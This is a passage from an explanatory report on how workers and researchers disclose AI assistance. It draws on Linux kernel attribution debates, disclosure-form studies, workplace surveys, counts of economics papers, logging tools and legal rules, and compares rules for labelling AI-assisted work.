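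By July some maintainers wanted to abandon the tag. In *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, Laurent Pinchart (2026) replied to a proposal by Jeff Layton, who argued that not everybody followed the rule, that it gave AI companies free advertising and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the same discussion that the tag was already useful for many of the patches he handled. Christian Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, preferred to let the maintainers of each part of the kernel decide. Corbet's patch of the same name would have shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". When he circulated it, he mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches.

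Many of the maintainers cared more about what a model had done than about which model somebody had used. One developer suggested tags ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Another, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had taught his AI agent to add notes such as "design, codegen, tests" to its commits. Pinchart, whom Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quotes, thought that most people in the discussion agreed on this point.

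The November 2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* has no section on the tag. Whoever submits a patch must still review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The documentation's separate *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* cover disclosure, and their June version exempted spelling fixes and reformatting. For more substantial changes, contributors should explain which tools they used, on which parts, with what prompts, and how they tested the result.

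When a contributor discloses AI use, the maintainer may treat the patch like any other, review it more closely, give it lower priority or reject it, so the contributor can't predict the consequences. Commit messages are also public, so a future employer could read the disclosure years later.

### Statements of who did what

IBM's researchers built the AI Attribution Toolkit in response to their developers' reluctance and to the authorship survey by He, Houde and Weisz. Users answer three main questions, about how much of the work the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The toolkit then produces a standard statement, short or long, in the style of the Creative Commons licences that people attach to photographs. The scheme is voluntary and relies on users to answer honestly. IBM Research says it doesn't yet know whether making disclosure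 easier will make people more open.

Workers could lose less credit by describing how they used AI than by putting a yes-or-no label on their work. Kim and colleagues found that workers who did the creative core themselves recovered most of their lost pay, but a yes-or-no label doesn't show who did that part. In Wei and colleagues' survey, many of the people who were cautious about disclosure preferred to describe how they had used AI. One feared that others would otherwise assume AI had written most or all of the code.

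The best evidence on what people write in AI disclosure statements comes from academic authors. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built DAISY, a web form where authors report how much AI contributed to each of six activities, including brainstorming, coding and drafting. Authors also report which tools they used and how they reviewed the output, and DAISY turns their answers into a statement they can edit. Filling in the form takes about five to ten minutes.

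In one study, 31 researchers each chose a paper they had helped to write and drafted a disclosure statement for it, first on their own and then with the DAISY form. Publishers commonly ask for six elements, such as the tool's name and where in the paper the authors used it. The unaided statements contained an average of 1.90 of these elements, and those drafted with the form contained 4.42. The share of statements that described how much AI had contributed rose from 13% to 74%.

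One author first wrote that ChatGPT had helped with grammar. After completing the form, the author also disclosed that AI had drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. The author may not have been hiding anything, since a person asked in general terms may think of grammar first.

Authors were no less comfortable using the fuller statements. Their average comfort was 6.68 out of 10 for the unaided statement, 7.16 for the form's version and 8.00 for the edited one, although these differences could easily be due to chance.

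The size of the improvement is uncertain. Everyone wrote the unaided statement first, so some of the gain could come from having a second attempt. The form also prompted authors for most of the elements that the researchers then counted. Nobody rated the authors, so the study can't show whether a fuller statement would lower their credit. Authors can also edit out whatever looks bad. One edited the text to make it "clearer and safer for authors to disclose".

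### What colleagues think they owe each other

Microsoft employees mostly want to know whether the sender has checked the work, which a form like DAISY can capture only in part. Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 of them and surveyed 1,534, of whom about 990 answered the question about colleagues' use of AI. Two researchers approved a list of categories, and three AI models sorted the answers into them. The researchers kept an answer in a category only if at least two analysts agreed.

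In September 2026, researchers published a list of 15 norms they call AI work etiquette. It covers what senders should do before sharing AI-assisted work, what they should declare, what they shouldn't leave to the reader, and when they should use AI at all.

| What the sender should do | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Read and verify the work before sending it | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to explain it and answer for it | 21.8% |
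| Challenge the model instead of accepting its answer | 16.6% |
| Disclose that AI helped, and how much | 11.9% |
| Explain what they checked | 4.8% |
| Make clear how finished the work is | 1.7% |

Only a few people mentioned explaining what they had checked, but it may be the most useful thing to disclose. One respondent didn't mind colleagues working through a problem with AI as long as they were "clear what & how much you validated". Suppose the analyst writes that she compared every growth rate with the client's accounts but didn't check the competitor figures. Her manager then knows which figures still need checking. He also learns about work she did herself, which he ordinarily wouldn't hear about and so couldn't give her credit for.

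Workers who disclose how they checked AI output may still not get credit for the checks. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people trusted a worker less for using AI even when she told them that a human had reviewed the output. But that statement is vaguer than a list of checks, and easier to make without having checked anything.

The respondents also described limits on what disclosure can excuse. Some objected to colleagues using AI to write personal messages, such as a retirement note, because these are meant to show that somebody took the trouble to write them. Disclosing the AI use would hardly help there. Others blamed the employer. One agreed that crediting AI was good practice, but said everyone put their work through it because the company told them to.

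### One paper in five

Economists' working papers are public, so outsiders can count how often they disclose AI use, which they cannot do for staff inside a firm. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, searched 56,585 records from 24 series, including those of universities and central banks, for statements that the authors had used generative AI. The share of papers with such a statement rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five between July and October 2026. About four in five of the statements that Fourie could classify described work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, and most of the rest covered only writing.

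Fourie's own paper discloses more about its use of AI than most office workers would volunteer about a report. It credits Gemini 4 Argon with drafting the text, Claude Fable with editing it and coordinating the revision, and GPT-6 Astra with helping on the code.

Working in a team should make disclosure easier, because "we used AI" doesn't identify who did. Fourie models this. Suppose a researcher known to be the AI user loses 12 points of reputation, and readers think there is an even chance that a paper without a statement used AI. A sole author then loses 6 points on average by staying silent and 12 by disclosing, a difference of 6. Readers divide their suspicion among a team, so each of three authors loses 2 points by staying silent and 4 by disclosing, a difference of only 2.

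The data don't fit this prediction. Overall, authors working alone disclosed AI use more often than teams did. When Fourie compared papers by the same economist, the difference disappeared, and no team size had a clearly higher or lower rate. One possible reason is that a larger team is more likely to include somebody who objects to the statement. Most of the variation in disclosure comes from about four of the 24 series, so this isn't a strong test. Still, the results give employers little reason to expect that a team-wide label would make people more honest about using AI.

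A lack of disclosure is poor evidence that authors didn't use AI. Fourie also ran a detector that flags prose resembling AI writing, and only about one in eight of the flagged papers disclosed any AI use. Some of the others may be false alarms, since the detector measures only resemblance. But it also misses many papers that used AI, flagging only about one in seven of those that disclosed it. For example, it can't detect that an economist used a model to clean her data if she wrote the paper herself.

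Economists named an average of 0.55 more research assistants in papers that disclosed AI use than in their other papers, a difference of about two-thirds of the usual number. The whole difference came from papers that used AI for tasks such as coding and data work. Fourie's explanation is that AI makes extra analyses easier to run, so researchers take on wider projects that need more help. Another possibility is that people who keep careful records list both their tools and their assistants. Disclosing AI use didn't seem to reduce the credit given to junior staff.

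### Records that software keeps

An automatic record does not rely on workers' memory or honesty. Bansal and Gangwani's *CreditMap* describes a system for scientists that intercepts requests to AI models and logs who contributed what. It links each entry mathematically to the one before, so changing an old entry leaves a detectable break. Over 45 recorded sessions, it distinguished an average of 6.7 kinds of contribution, compared with 4.7 under CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles that scientific journals use.

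Such a log can prove that the analyst asked a model for three options at 10:14 on Tuesday, but it can't rule out that she also asked another model on her phone, or show how hard she thought before choosing an option. It also makes her AI use visible to anyone with access, and visibility led Almog's freelancers to follow less of the AI's good advice. A log's effect on people's behaviour therefore depends mainly on who can open it.

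### Duties from outside the firm

Professional rules can affect credit by changing what a firm may charge for. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the American Bar Association advised lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for the time they spend. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to prompt an AI system for a draft can bill for those 15 minutes and for reviewing the result, but not for the hours she would have spent writing it herself. If a client asks whether she used AI, she should tell them. The opinion is advisory, and the binding rules come from individual states.

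This is fair to clients but awkward for a junior lawyer whose firm judges her by billable hours. Using AI lowers her total, so unless the firm changes what it counts, she loses credit even if every partner admires how she uses it.

Hwang and colleagues mention the EU's AI Act among the laws that require people to disclose AI use in specific cases. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Separately, companies that provide AI systems must mark the output so that software can detect it.

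The Act's disclosure duty for text doesn't cover internal documents such as memos and appraisals, or the analyst's report to a single client, because they aren't published to inform the public. A government report like Deloitte's might fall under the duty if an EU country published it, but the exemption depends on whether somebody reviewed the text, and a reviewer can miss an invented footnote. In practice, the firm or its client has to decide how much staff disclose.

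### Choosing between the rules

A good rule would help reviewers find errors, let the firm verify what people disclosed, and take little credit away from honest workers, without leading anyone to avoid AI on tasks where it helps. None of the rules does all of this.

| Rule | Does it help checking? | Does it lower the worker's credit? | Can anyone verify it? | Does it discourage useful AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
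| No rule | No | Only if others suspect or discover AI use | There is nothing to verify | Little |
| Yes-or-no label | Somewhat, until nearly all work carries it | Often | Rarely | Probably, where AI users lose credit |
| Statement of who did what | Yes, by pointing to the parts AI worked on | Probably less than a label, if the worker did the core | Partly, from drafts | Probably less than a label, though it takes longer |
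| Automatic record | Yes, if the reviewer reads it | Yes, if evaluators see it | Yes, for the tools it covers | Yes, if evaluators see it |

For important work such as a client report, a short statement of what the AI did and what the worker checked seems best. A label is quicker, but it leaves the reader to guess how much the AI did, and evaluators seem to overestimate it. For a two-line email, even a label probably isn't worth the trouble. A firm can make false statements riskier by asking for the drafts behind a few randomly chosen reports, which is less intrusive than logging every prompt.

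Compulsory disclosure won't protect a worker's reputation, since trust fell in Schilke and Reimann's experiments whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Who receives the disclosure matters more, and a firm could send it to the reviewer but not to the person who rates the author.

That could change the analyst's decision. In the earlier example, her standing was worth 100 points if her manager never learned that she used AI, 80 if she told him and 60 if she hid it and he found out. Suppose she tells only a reviewer, who passes it on to the manager with probability *l*. Her standing is then worth 100 − 20*l* points on average. If she tells nobody and the chance of exposure is *q*, it is worth 100 − 40*q* on average. Telling the reviewer is better if *l* is less than twice *q*. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, that means he would have to pass it on less than one time in five.

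The manager would lose some information he could reasonably use, because a good report is weaker evidence of ability when AI helped to write it. The firm could tell him what share of his team's reports involved AI, without naming anyone, and he could then discount them all equally. That would be unfair to an analyst who had written hers unaided, so the firm might let people volunteer that they had worked without AI and have the reviewer confirm it from their drafts. But the manager could then infer that everyone who volunteered nothing had used AI.

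The arrangement also needs one person to check the work and another to rate its author. In software teams the reviewer is usually a colleague, but a company that collects peer feedback, as Shopify does, may ask that colleague about the author's AI use a few months later. The analyst's manager both reads her reports and rates her. To try the arrangement, he would have to ask another consultant to check her next report and not tell him how she wrote it.
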